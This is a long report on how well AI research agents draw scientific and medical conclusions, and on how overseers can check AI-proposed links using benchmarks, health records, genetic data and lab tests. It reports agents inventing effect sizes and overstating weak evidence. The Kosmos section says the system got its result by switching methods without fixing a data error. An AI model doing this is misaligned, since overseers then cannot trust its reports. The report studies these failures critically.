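The results for the three newer models in the middle of the table come from a September 2026 update, which tested seven models on 185 recent reviews. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol clearly beat the earlier best score of 0.337, but the questions were different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The other six models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The live dashboard, SciConBench, adds the latest model from each of seven laboratories every month, and an overseer can look for their model there.

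These scores look worse than they are, because even a true fact lowers factual precision if the review doesn't mention it. In the clean room, the reviews supported 45% of o3-deep-research's facts and contradicted 6%. Some of the other 49% may be correct details that the reviewers left out. Jung and colleagues also submitted the reviews' own conclusions as answers, which scored 0.95. This shows that the scoring method works, but it is not a human baseline, since no second team of experts answered the questions independently. Such a team would probably score well below 0.95.

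#### Contradictions

Contradictions are more worrying than missing or extra facts. Between 44.8% and 84.0% of conclusions contained at least one fact that the review contradicted, depending on the system and whether it could access the reviews. In the clean room alone, the range was 44.8% to 80.6%.

The length of the answers explains much of this range. DR Tulu, a small research agent, had the lowest figure but also the worst F1 score. The reviews contradicted 5.3% of its facts and 4.5% of gpt-5.1's. But DR Tulu wrote about 16 facts per conclusion and gpt-5.1 about 53, so gpt-5.1 had many more chances to make a mistake.

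Labeling errors could also inflate these percentages. If the labeling model wrongly marked 1% of facts as contradicted, a conclusion with 53 facts would have a 41% chance of at least one false contradiction. In a validation sample, the model's labels matched the doctors' agreed verdicts on 83% of facts.

Some contradictions are serious. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" shows that the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low and described the effect as inconclusive for major outcomes such as heart attacks and strokes.

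Other contradictions are less clear. On bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no significant benefit from early open surgery. The review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues count this as reversing the direction of the effect, but early open surgery is only one way to remove a clot. The agent may have described those trials correctly but missed the rest of the evidence.

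#### Where the agents went wrong

Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs to find out where the failures began. In 18 of them, the agent failed while combining the evidence. Some agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, sometimes after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. In six logs, the agent had trouble finding or choosing sources, for example by preferring older studies to newer and better ones. Some logs had both kinds of failure. Twenty logs are too few for exact rates, but better search tools clearly won't solve most of the problem.

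OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, had access to the reviews and had the highest F1 score in the table, but 50.8% of its conclusions still contradicted the review at least once. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, 2026) reports that models were overconfident and, unlike human experts, were not skeptical of low-quality findings. In literature-based discovery, an agent may therefore present a weak premise as an established one.

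### Persuasive mechanisms and supported ones

An AI system can make a candidate link more convincing by describing a mechanism, a series of biological steps from A to C. Language models have learned enough biochemistry to write one for almost any pair. *HypoKG* (Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar, 2026) tested whether models use the evidence they receive or invent something plausible.

The researchers combined three biochemical databases into a knowledge graph and selected 550 paths, each running from an enzyme to a rare disease through several intermediates. For 520 of the 550 enzyme-disease pairs, they found no PubMed paper that mentioned both, which makes the task much closer to literature-based discovery than SciConBench is.

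Six language models each wrote four hypotheses per path, or 13,200 in total. The model received only the enzyme for one hypothesis, the enzyme and the disease (the two endpoints) for another, and the whole path for the other two. Its instructions for one of those two were to focus on the strongest step, and for the other to explain first which steps were meaningful.

Other language models then scored each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on five criteria. One was evidence proportionality, or how well the strength of the claim matched the evidence the model had.

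| What the model saw | Relevance | Specific mechanism | Testability | Novelty | Evidence proportionality | Total (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme only | 1.01 | 3.09 | 4.04 | 2.74 | 1.55 | 12.43 |
| Full path, focus on strongest step | 2.91 | 3.18 | 3.47 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 15.14 |
| Full path, explain steps first | 2.90 | 3.16 | 3.42 | 2.70 | 2.78 | 14.96 |
| Enzyme and disease only | 3.37 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 3.58 | 2.58 | 16.68 |

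The models that saw only the two endpoints got the highest total score, beating the models that saw the full path on every criterion except evidence proportionality. An overseer who chose hypotheses by total score would therefore tend to pick those with less evidence behind them.

Some of this gap may come from the instructions. The endpoint-only prompt required the model to connect the enzyme to the named disease, while one of the full-path prompts told it not to feel pressure to do so, which would lower that prompt's relevance score. But about half of the gap comes from novelty, and a model that doesn't have to follow a path has more freedom to be original.

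Okonkwo and colleagues then asked three experts with PhDs to score the hypotheses for 55 of the paths on evidence proportionality alone. The experts read them in random order, without being told what the model had seen. The two full-path versions averaged 3.48 and 3.18, and the endpoint-only version averaged 2.11. In 50 of the 55 cases, all three experts flagged the endpoint-only hypothesis as making a speculative leap. The gap between full-path and endpoint-only hypotheses was much larger in the experts' scores than in the language models' scores, where it was only about 0.2 points across the whole benchmark.

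This is good evidence that experts can recognize unsupported mechanisms, but it has limitations. The experts were collaborators of the research team. The blinding was probably imperfect, since a hypothesis that names several intermediates obviously came from a model that was given them. A model that is given no path has to guess the steps in between, so it can avoid a speculative leap only by labeling its guesses as such or by relying on established biochemistry.

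#### The shuffled-path control

A model could do well with a full path just by mentioning the entities in it. To find out whether the order mattered, Okonkwo and colleagues kept the enzyme and the disease in place and rearranged the steps between them:

original: enzyme → B1 → B2 → B3 → disease

shuffled: enzyme → B3 → B1 → B2 → disease

Excluding paths with fewer than three intermediates left 518 paths. The models received the same instructions as before, so only the order of the path had changed. Evidence proportionality fell from 2.81 to 2.01 with the first set of instructions, and from 2.73 to 2.13 with the second. Novelty did not change significantly.

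Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that the models had used the structure of the path, and the results for individual models favor this explanation. When the path was shuffled, the score of Qwen3-235B, a large model, fell by 1.11 points with the first instructions and 0.80 with the second. The score of BioMistral-7B, a much smaller model, fell by only 0.20 and 0.02, as one would expect if it had made little use of the path from the start. If scores had fallen only because a shuffled path makes little biological sense, and so makes any hypothesis based on it look poorly supported, both models should have lost about as much.

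However, a model can follow a path faithfully and still describe a mechanism that doesn't exist, because the path itself may be unsound. Three experts reviewed all 550 paths and rejected none, but they considered only about 40% directly supported at every step. Many of the others ran through entities that have a great many connections in the databases, such as congenital lactase deficiency. This is the same problem as linking Raynaud's disease to fish oil through "patient".

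#### High scores without evidence of truth

The scoring guide for HypoKG includes sample hypotheses about primary hyperoxaluria type 1, a rare disease in which the body makes too much oxalate. One is that mutations in the AGXT gene cause the disease by disrupting the breakdown of a precursor of oxalate. This is textbook biology, and it scored 14 out of 25, with the lowest possible mark for novelty. Another is that the disease may be more severe when a different enzyme, CDO1, is also impaired, because the substances that then build up could reduce the supply of a cofactor. It scored 25 out of 25, although Okonkwo and colleagues say they don't claim that any experiment has confirmed it.

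An overseer shouldn't read a high score for a hypothesis as a high probability that it is true. In this example, the known fact scored 11 points lower than the untested idea. That makes sense for judging research ideas, because researchers don't need an AI system to propose what textbooks already contain. Okonkwo and colleagues did not check whether any of the 13,200 hypotheses were correct.

### What experts can and cannot detect by reading

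An expert who reads the sources can find misquotations, such as a reversed effect or an invented number, and overreach, such as "may" changed to "does" or an unsupported step in a mechanism. These errors are common in all three audits, so careful reading should catch many bad claims.

Checking that citations exist does not show that they support a claim. Park, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology*, had a model explain how low doses of radiation change cells. Their software checked only that each cited item was among the material the model had received, and made the model try again when one wasn't. It found no invalid citations in the hypotheses, but it did not check whether the cited items supported them. There were also no known mechanisms to compare the hypotheses with.

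Careful reading is also slow. The doctors who labeled facts for SciConBench took about six minutes per fact, with the Cochrane review in front of them. At that rate, checking a typical clean-room conclusion from o3-deep-research, with about 30 facts, would take three hours. Even then, two doctors agreed on only 69% of the facts when judging whether a review supported or contradicted them. An overseer with limited time could start with the synthesis statements, which were wrong most often in the Kosmos audit, and with the premises the link depends on.

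Reading alone cannot show whether an untested link is true, because the sources would be the same either way. Before the CAST trial, an expert could have confirmed both premises of the case for encainide. The expert could also have objected, correctly, that nobody had shown that suppressing the extra heartbeats saved lives. But that objection applies to every candidate link before a trial, including the ones that turn out to be true.

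In the earlier invented example with 10,000 candidates, confirming both premises raised the share of true links from 1% to 3%. A perfect audit of this kind can offer a similar gain. Experts may be able to do better by using knowledge that isn't in the sources, such as experience with a drug's side effects, but none of these audits measured that ability.

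## Tests on patient data and genetic data

Reading the sources can't show whether A affects C, but data on both often already exist. Hospitals record what doctors prescribe and what illnesses patients later develop, and research collections called biobanks hold genetic data on hundreds of thousands of people. An analyst can check a candidate link against these data fairly cheaply, without giving anyone a drug.

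Testing a claim on data that helped produce it has little value. Any pattern the system found in that data will still be there, whether or not it exists anywhere else.

### Comparing treated and untreated patients

Suppose a system proposes that a certain blood pressure drug lowers the risk of dementia. An analyst could test this on health records in four steps:

1. Select people who have high blood pressure but no sign of dementia.
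2. Find those who start taking the drug, and compare them with people who start a different blood pressure drug at about the same time. (People who take nothing may be healthier, or may simply avoid doctors.)
3. Match the groups, or adjust statistically, for age, smoking, other diseases and anything else that might affect both the choice of drug and the risk of dementia.
4. Count new dementia diagnoses in each group from the first prescription onward.

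This comparison measures A and C in the same people, unlike a chain of premises. An unexpected harm, like that of encainide, therefore counts toward the result even if nobody knows how the drug causes it. Counting outcomes from the first prescription also makes reverse causation less likely, although dementia can begin years before diagnosis.

Confounding is harder to remove. According to Stanford HAI, if analysts could control for every confounder, the result of such a study should match that of a randomized trial. In practice, they can adjust only for what the records contain, and records often don't show how ill a patient was. In *Causal knowledge graph analysis identifies adverse drug effects*, Toonsi, Schofield and Hoehndorf (2025) used the number of other diseases and prescriptions as a rough substitute for severity.

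The researchers also generated 94,171 hypotheses that a drug for one disease contributes to the onset of another. They tested these on data from UK Biobank, which follows half a million British adults, and on the records of 364,627 patients at a Boston hospital. The method reproduced known side effects with high precision and identified possible new ones.

If every hypothesis had been false, about 4,700 would still have passed an ordinary 5% significance test, so Toonsi and colleagues applied a correction for multiple testing. This reduces false positives caused by chance, but not those caused by confounding. 81,610 of the hypotheses also came from pairs of diseases that tend to occur together in UK Biobank, so the Boston records are a more independent test of those hypotheses.

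### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the drug cannot affect. If an analysis finds an effect on it, the analysis is flawed, and leftover confounding is a likely reason.

In an invented example, people who take the blood pressure drug are 20% less likely to develop dementia after all adjustments, a risk ratio of 0.80. The analyst repeats the comparison for injuries to car passengers, which the drug should not affect, and gets a ratio of 0.85 instead of 1. Perhaps doctors tend to give this drug to people who are healthier or more careful. If the same bias affects the dementia result, the corrected ratio is 0.80/0.85, or 0.94, and most of the apparent benefit disappears.

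The ratio for one negative control can differ from 1 by chance, so it is better to use dozens. If 50 negative controls gave ratios between 0.75 and 1.05, a ratio of 0.80 for dementia would be unremarkable, even with a tiny p-value. But the controls need to share the confounders of the real outcome. For example, passenger injuries may show that one group is more cautious, but probably not that it has healthier kidneys.

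### Mining the literature for confounders

Analysts usually rely on experts to list the confounders. Scott Malec and colleagues tried to automate this with the methods of literature-based discovery. Instead of a B between A and C, their search looks for a disease that leads doctors to prescribe the drug and that also causes the suspected side effect:

prescription of the drug ← disease → side effect

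The search returned "metabolic disorder" for acarbose (a diabetes drug) and heart attacks. Researchers who ignored this factor might blame acarbose for heart attacks that diabetes had caused.

*Using the Literature to Construct Causal Models for Pharmacovigilance* (Malec, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2018) tested the approach on 2.2 million outpatient records from about 364,000 people in the Houston area. It used a standard set of 399 pairs, each a drug and one of four harms: heart attack, stomach or intestinal bleeding, kidney injury and liver injury. In some pairs the drug is known to cause the harm, and the rest are negative controls, with no evidence that it does.

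For each pair, the system took up to 50 possible confounders from SemRep statements and used the patient records to check whether each one appeared to influence both the drug and the harm, stopping once five had passed. Five confounders can be combined in 31 ways, so the system built 31 models. The pair's score was the fraction of models that still had an arrow from the drug to the harm, so 7 of 31 gave a score of 0.23. Real side effects should score higher than negative controls.

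About 90% of the proposed confounders passed the check against the records. Adjusting for confounders raised the AUC, the chance that a real side effect ranks above a negative control, by about 0.07. Most of the improvement came from bleeding and kidney injury. For heart attacks and liver injury, the results were barely better than guessing. The overall gain was still larger than the gain of about 0.02 in *Literature-Based Discovery of Confounding in Observational Clinical Data* (2017), an earlier study of the same records.

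Malec and colleagues also report that the false discovery rate fell from 0.50 to 0.38. However, the formula they print is for precision, so the drop would mean that performance got worse. Since the AUC improved, a misprint seems more likely.

In a later analysis, *Using computable knowledge mined from the literature to elucidate confounders* (Malec, 2020) adjusted for ten confounders from the literature. The AUC for separating real side effects from negative controls was 0.628 (95% confidence interval 0.556 to 0.720), against 0.507 (0.431 to 0.583) for a simple unadjusted test. The unadjusted test was therefore no better than chance, and even the adjusted analysis is far too unreliable to settle a claim.

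Adjusting for the wrong variable can make an analysis worse. In *CausalKnowledgeTrace*, Upadhayaya, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) searched the literature for variables related to both high blood pressure and Alzheimer's disease, and sorted them by role. They found 39 confounders, which an analyst should consider adjusting for. They also found 11 mediators, which lie on the path from one disease to the other, so adjusting for them hides part of the real effect. Another 3 variables were colliders, such as death, which both diseases cause, and adjusting for these can create a false effect.

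The software put ischemia (poor blood supply) and inflammation in both of the first two groups. Both roles are biologically plausible, so an analyst would need to know whether the ischemia came before or after the high blood pressure. The underlying statements also contain errors. For example, SemRep extracted the statement that glucose affects insulin from a paper that found insulin release was unaffected.

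Other researchers have measured how many links from the literature can be confirmed in patient records. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* describes a study in which Jeong and colleagues used a language model to search 160,321 abstracts for pairs of drugs that might cause severe reactions when taken together. They found 111 possible interactions and confirmed 17 (15%) in two collections of health records, one covering about 3.18 million patients and the other 239,000. Nine of the 17 were missing from DrugBank, a standard drug database.

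The share of the 111 that are true could be higher or lower than 15%, because some of the other 94 may be real but too rare to detect, and some of the 17 may be due to confounding. For example, patients who took methadone with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin had almost 36 times the odds of dangerously weak breathing. But people who need ciprofloxacin have an infection, and a severe infection can impair breathing.

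### Mendelian randomization

Mendelian randomization avoids many of these problems by comparing people according to the genes they inherited. Davey Smith and Hemani (2014), in *Mendelian randomization*, explain that the method uses genetic variants with a firmly established effect on something that doctors or patients could change, such as the level of a protein. A child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random, much as participants in a randomized trial are assigned to treatments. A disease in later life can't change the variant, so reverse causation between the two is impossible.

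The method rests on three assumptions:

1. The variant affects A.
2. The variant and C have no common cause, such as ancestry.
3. The variant affects C only through A.

Under these assumptions, and if the effects are roughly linear, a simple ratio estimates the effect of A on C:

effect of A on C = effect of the variant on C / effect of the variant on A

Suppose each copy of a variant raises the blood level of a protein by 0.5 standard deviations and lowers the log odds of a disease by 0.10. Dividing the effect on the disease by the effect on the protein gives −0.10/0.5, or −0.20. Raising the protein by one standard deviation would multiply the odds of the disease by e^(−0.20), or 0.82, a reduction of 18%. If the standard error of the effect on the disease is 0.02, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.76 to 0.89. The two effects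 can come from separate studies, so researchers can often test a link using published results alone.

The third assumption causes the most trouble. If the variant also affects the disease by another route, the ratio becomes

true effect of A on C + (effect by the other route / effect of the variant on A)

In the example, the protein might do nothing while the variant lowers the log odds by 0.10 through a neighboring gene, and the estimate would still be −0.20. Variants with weak effects on A are especially risky. If the variant raised the protein by only 0.05 standard deviations, an effect of −0.01 on the log odds by another route would produce the same false result.

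Liu, Elsworth and colleagues (2020), in *EpiGraphDB*, give an example of a variant that might break this assumption. It lies in the gene TYK2 and is linked to Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the gut), psoriasis and the activity of eight other genes. These links bias the estimate if the genes affect the disease separately, but not if they act one after another on a single path to it. Several of the genes shared known pathways or interacted, while others had no known connection. When only one or two variants affect a protein, statistical methods can hardly distinguish the two situations, and knowledge of the pathways is incomplete.

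A variant may also appear to affect both A and C because people tend to inherit it together with a second variant that affects C. Colocalization analysis estimates the probability that a single variant causes both effects. For IL23R, a protein involved in inflammatory bowel disease, this probability was 75%. For a related protein, IL12B, it was below 1%, even though the Mendelian randomization result was very strong (p ≈ 10⁻³³). Doctors already treat the disease with ustekinumab, a drug that blocks IL12B, so an overseer who rejected IL12B because of the low probability would have been wrong.

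A sound genetic estimate may still mislead about a drug's effects. Inherited variants usually make a small difference over a lifetime, while a patient may take a drug for a few years in old age. A variant in the gene for a drug's target also doesn't reflect effects the drug has apart from that target, such as torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure.

### How often the literature and genetic data agree

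Liu and colleagues built EpiGraphDB, a database that puts Mendelian randomization estimates beside statements that SemRep extracted from papers, because the two sources have different weaknesses. Their results for inflammatory bowel disease include eight genes that they selected for having both kinds of evidence. For three of the eight, higher gene activity went with less disease. Most of the statements from papers described a gene only as "associated with" the disease, so they could not confirm or contradict the direction.

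In another example, the genetic data suggested that longer sleep lowers the risk of coronary heart disease, and a literature search found 839 overlapping statements that might explain why. One possible B was leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. The database contained two statements that leptin predisposes people to coronary heart disease. When Liu and colleagues looked up the source sentences, only one described leptin as a risk factor. The other reported that people who drank more sugary drinks had more heart disease and worse leptin levels. The strongest leptin statement in the search was the opposite, that leptin treats coronary artery disease.

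Liu and Gaunt (2024), in *Triangulating evidence in health sciences with Annotated Semantic Queries*, added a tool that extracts claims from a text and looks up both kinds of evidence. They ran it on the abstracts of 28,846 medical preprints from 2020 and 2021, and analyzed the 412 claims for which the database held evidence of both kinds, strong or weak. They don't give an overall rate of agreement, but they do give counts for claims that involve common terms:

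| Term in the claim | Claims with evidence | Literature supports | Genetic data support | Both support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 30 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Depressive disorder | 26 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Cancer | 19 | 8 | 15 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 13 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Genetic data supported 80% of the obesity claims that had support in the literature, but only a third of those about high blood pressure. An overseer shouldn't expect similar figures for a new candidate link, because these claims came from well-studied subjects and about 97% of the claims that the tool extracted never reached this stage. A claim may also lack genetic support only because the genetic estimate was too imprecise, so missing support doesn't mean that the data contradict the claim.

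The standard for support is also weak. For a claim that A causes or treats C, the rules require a genetic effect from A to C with a small p-value, so the same estimate could support both "A causes C" and "A treats C". The two kinds of evidence also aren't always independent. One claim, that obesity causes heart failure, came from a preprint that had itself used Mendelian randomization.

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) estimated that a drug program is 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to the market if genetic evidence links the drug's target to the disease. If 10% of programs without such evidence succeeded, 26% of those with it would, so most would still fail. The estimate is based on drugs that companies had already chosen to develop, so the advantage may be different for links that come straight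 from an AI search.

### Kosmos on superoxide dismutase 2

Kosmos, whose synthesis statements did badly in the expert audit, has used Mendelian randomization to make a claim of its own. Mitchener and colleagues gave it two public datasets and specified which software packages to use. One dataset was a genetic study of T1 time, a measurement from heart scans that rises when scar tissue (fibrosis) builds up in the heart muscle. The other listed genetic variants that affect protein levels in the blood.

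Kosmos concluded that high blood levels of superoxide dismutase 2 (SOD2), an antioxidant enzyme, may reduce fibrosis. Its estimated effect on T1 time was −0.231 (p = 4 × 10⁻¹³). Human researchers who had analyzed the same data got −0.258, and SOD2 was their strongest result too. In each analysis, 32 proteins passed a significance threshold corrected for about 1,420 tests, and 31 of them were the same.

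This is good evidence that Kosmos can carry out a prescribed analysis. It adds little to the case for SOD2, because a variant that affected the heart by another route would have distorted both analyses equally. Colocalization did favor a single shared variant, with a probability above 99.9% in both analyses. Kosmos's first attempt failed, partly because many p-values were stored as zero, and it reached that figure by switching to another method without fixing the error.

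T1 time is also an indirect measure of scarring, since it rises with swelling too. Most earlier evidence on SOD2 is about what it does inside mouse cells, not its level in human blood. The mechanism proposed by Kosmos is that one variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule binds and regulates SOD2, but databases of predicted binding sites list no such site there. Mitchener and colleagues reported in November 2025 that laboratory tests of this mechanism were under way.

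### Kosmos against random genes

The same month, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), who had no part in developing Kosmos, tested three of its hypotheses about radiation. Their paper, *When AI Does Science*, compared the genes Kosmos had chosen with thousands of genes, or sets of genes, picked at random.

Random gene lists are needed as a baseline because the activity of many genes rises and falls together. In a fast-growing tumor, hundreds of genes may be more active than usual, and the tumor may also be more likely to return. Almost any list that includes a few of those genes will then predict recurrence. An ordinary significance test checks only whether a list predicts recurrence at all, which is too easy a standard to meet. Random genes work like negative controls in health records, because they show how large an "effect" the data produce when there is nothing special to find.

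| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random picks that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of DNA repair genes predicts the response of p53, a gene that reacts to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.4% |
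| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |
| The same twelve genes | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

Nusrat and Nusrat judged the CDO1 claim well supported, the twelve-gene claim uncertain and the p53 claim false. They found no support for OGT, which was part of the same hypothesis as CDO1.

The baseline mattered most for the twelve genes. Their hazard ratio, which measures how quickly the risk of recurrence rises with the activity of the genes, had a p-value of 0.007 in an ordinary test, but more than a third of random gene sets did just as well. The twelve genes did better on concordance, the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher score relapses first. Guessing would give 0.5. Concordance is probably the fairer comparison, because the hazard ratio is given per unit of average gene activity. A random set whose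 activity barely varies between patients can therefore have a large hazard ratio and still be useless for telling them apart.

The data did not support the p53 claim, and the correlation ran in the wrong direction, but four cell lines are too few to refute the claim, so "false" is too strong. With four lines, even a perfect rank correlation in either direction would arise by chance one time in twelve, so no result could have been significant at the 5% level. Shuffling the four lines produces a correlation as strong as the observed one 75% of the time, almost exactly the figure for random genes.

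"Well supported" also overstates the evidence for CDO1, because Nusrat and Nusrat tested the claim on the same 16 cell lines that Kosmos had analyzed. If 0.4% of genes do as well as CDO1, that is about 80 of the roughly 20,000 human genes that make proteins. A system that searched the data for strong correlations would be expected to return one of those 80, which would then easily beat a random gene. CDO1 may also be only a marker. The genes that radiation activated were typical of the basal-like subtype of breast cancer, so the subtype could explain both the CDO1 activity and the response.

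Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that independent data or an experiment would be a better test. Testing other cell lines could show whether the correlation holds outside these 16, and switching CDO1 off before irradiating the cells could show whether the gene affects the response.

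## Laboratory tests of AI-proposed links

In a laboratory experiment, researchers change A, for example by adding a drug to half of a set of identical cell cultures, and see whether C changes. Confounding can't explain the result as it can in patient records, because which cultures get the drug doesn't depend on anything about the cells. But the C measured in the laboratory is usually a stand-in for a disease. Experiments are also expensive, so researchers test only a few of a system's proposals, usually the ones they like best. To interpret a success, an overseer needs to know how many proposals the system made, who chose among them, how many were tested, and what the researchers compared them with.

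### Early tests

Wren and colleagues tested one of their own predictions in 2004. They ranked compounds by the terms each shared with cardiac hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, and chose chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic drug, from the list. They gave mice isoproterenol to cause hypertrophy and found less thickening in those that also received chlorpromazine. The mice given only isoproterenol were a fair comparison for judging chlorpromazine, but the experiment didn't test the ranking, because one success doesn't show how the other compounds on the list would have done.

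A project by IBM and Baylor College of Medicine came closer to testing a ranking. In 2014 Spangler and colleagues described a system that searched abstracts to find kinases not yet known to act on the tumor-suppressing protein p53. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. Humans have only about 500, so the candidates were few and known in advance. In 2018 Choi and colleagues reported that many of the top-ranked kinases did bind and modify p53, more than expected by chance (p = 0.005). They identified six likely new p53 kinases and studied one, NEK2, in detail.

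Bakkar and colleagues (2018) similarly used IBM's Watson system to study amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common motor neuron disease. Watson ranked more than 1,500 RNA-binding proteins by how closely the papers about them resembled papers about proteins already linked to ALS. The researchers then examined the top ten in tissue from patients and from people without neurological disease. Five proteins not previously linked to ALS were altered in the patients.

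Five of Watson's ten proteins were altered, but tissue full of dying nerve cells probably differs from healthy tissue in a great many proteins, so a random selection might also include several altered ones. A comparison with randomly chosen proteins, like the random gene lists Nusrat and Nusrat used to test Kosmos, would address this. If three of ten randomly chosen RNA-binding proteins had also been altered, Watson's ranking would have added little. An altered protein may also be a result of the disease rather than a cause.

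### Co-Scientist on leukemia

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of language-model agents that write hypotheses, criticize them and rank them by comparing them in pairs. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) used it to look for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible drug-cancer pairs. They chose acute myeloid leukemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, for laboratory tests.

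Cancer specialists read the 30 top-ranked proposals for AML and picked five drugs, favoring those that act on several of the biological processes involved in relapse. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the survival of leukemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. The widely quoted figure of three out of five is correct, but it measures the combined performance of the system and the specialists. Nobody tested the other 25 proposals or, for comparison, five drugs that the specialists had picked without the system.

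Gottweis and colleagues describe the three successes as candidates with existing evidence, so these weren't hidden links either. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, had already been through a phase II trial in AML.

In a separate test, closer to literature-based discovery, Co-Scientist had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence in AML. It worked without expert feedback or the gene-dependency scores it could otherwise use. Experts reviewed the ranked list and chose the top three (nanvuranlat, leflunomide and KIRA6), but only KIRA6 had much effect.

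KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Other researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in AML. Co-Scientist's assessment of its own idea mentioned this work and rated the idea as only moderately novel. The term "repurposing" applies only loosely, because KIRA6 is a research compound and not an approved drug.

The results varied greatly between cell lines. The table gives the concentration that cut growth by half, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

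| Cell line | Type | Concentration of KIRA6 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | AML | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 | AML | 144 nM |
| TK6 | Not leukemia (control) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 | AML | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 | AML | 1,750 nM |

Whether KIRA6 counts as a success depends on the leukemia cell line. Gottweis and colleagues emphasize a promising result: KIRA6 halved the growth of KG-1a cells at one-eighteenth the concentration needed for the control cells. But it was barely more toxic to NOMO-1 than to the control cells, and halving the growth of the other two leukemia lines took about five and ten times the concentration needed for the control cells. A dose high enough to treat a leukemia like MOLM-13 might do more damage to healthy cells than to the leukemia.

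The same problem could also make an effective drug look ineffective. The reported failures of nanvuranlat and leflunomide were in MOLM-13, the cell line that KIRA6 affected least. If the researchers had judged KIRA6 on MOLM-13 alone, it might have looked like a failure too.

KIRA6 may also kill the cells through a different mechanism from the one proposed. Mahameed and colleagues found in 2019 that it strongly inhibits KIT, a growth-signal receptor that is often active in AML. Counting dead cells can't distinguish the effect of inhibiting KIT from that of blocking IRE1α. An experimenter could check by deleting the IRE1α gene and adding KIRA6 again. If the cells still died, the proposed mechanism would be wrong, even though the prediction about the drug was right.

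Gottweis and colleagues also tested seven drug combinations for synergy, meaning a greater effect together than the drugs' separate effects would predict. The combinations were mostly synergistic in MOLM-13 cells, but the results were mixed in KG-1a cells, where some drugs partly cancelled each other out.

### Co-Scientist on liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz, a medical researcher at Stanford, asked Co-Scientist for drugs to treat liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. The results are in Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. The usual summary is that two of the AI's three drugs worked and neither of Peltz's two did. For example, Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes a test of five drugs. The ratio is right, but it counts targets and not drugs:

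| Target | Chosen by | Compounds tested | Compounds that reduced fibrosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | 1 (vorinostat) | 1 |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | 3 |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | 0 |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | 0 |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | 0 |

All five targets are proteins that help switch genes on or off. Counted by compound, four out of five worked, compared with none out of two. But the three BRD4 inhibitors do much the same thing, so counting them as three separate successes would exaggerate the evidence. Of the four compounds that worked, only vorinostat, a cancer drug, was already approved for patients.

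The laboratory grew tiny clusters of human liver cells from stem cells and added TGFβ, a protein that triggers scarring (fibrosis). Cells glowed if they made collagen, the main component of scar tissue, so the researchers could measure fibrosis from images. The assay itself had good controls. Clusters without TGFβ showed what healthy tissue looked like, and three types of drug already known to block fibrosis in this system blocked it again.

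The comparison between Peltz and Co-Scientist is much weaker. If two of the five targets had succeeded at random, there would be a 30% chance that both were among Co-Scientist's three. Peltz was also only one researcher, so the result wouldn't show how Co-Scientist compares with experts in general.

Animal evidence supported Peltz's choices. EZH2 inhibitors had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, but the one tested here had no effect. Either the mouse results don't apply to human cells, or the clusters lack something important. They contain no immune cells, for instance, which play a large part in liver disease. Neither success nor failure in this assay proves whether a drug works.

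#### How new the links were

According to the *Nature* feature *What's it like to work with an AI team of virtual scientists?* (Jones, 2025), Peltz was astonished that the AI had focused on epigenetic changes (changes in how genes are switched on and off), the theme of a grant proposal he had just written. But the prompt had included the phrase "epigenomic changes" in its question about liver fibrosis, so the theme was already given and the AI's contribution was to choose among epigenetic targets.

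Other researchers had tested vorinostat for this purpose. Jones reports that Peltz found only two papers in PubMed on vorinostat and liver fibrosis. Guan and colleagues cite three, one on cells and two on rodents. The cell study, *Suberoylanilide hydroxamic acid suppresses hepatic stellate cells activation* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2015), found that the drug reduced collagen production in a line of human stellate cells, which produce much of the scar tissue in a damaged liver. A 2024 review, *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option*, describes a fourth paper, from 2021, with similar results in the same cell line.

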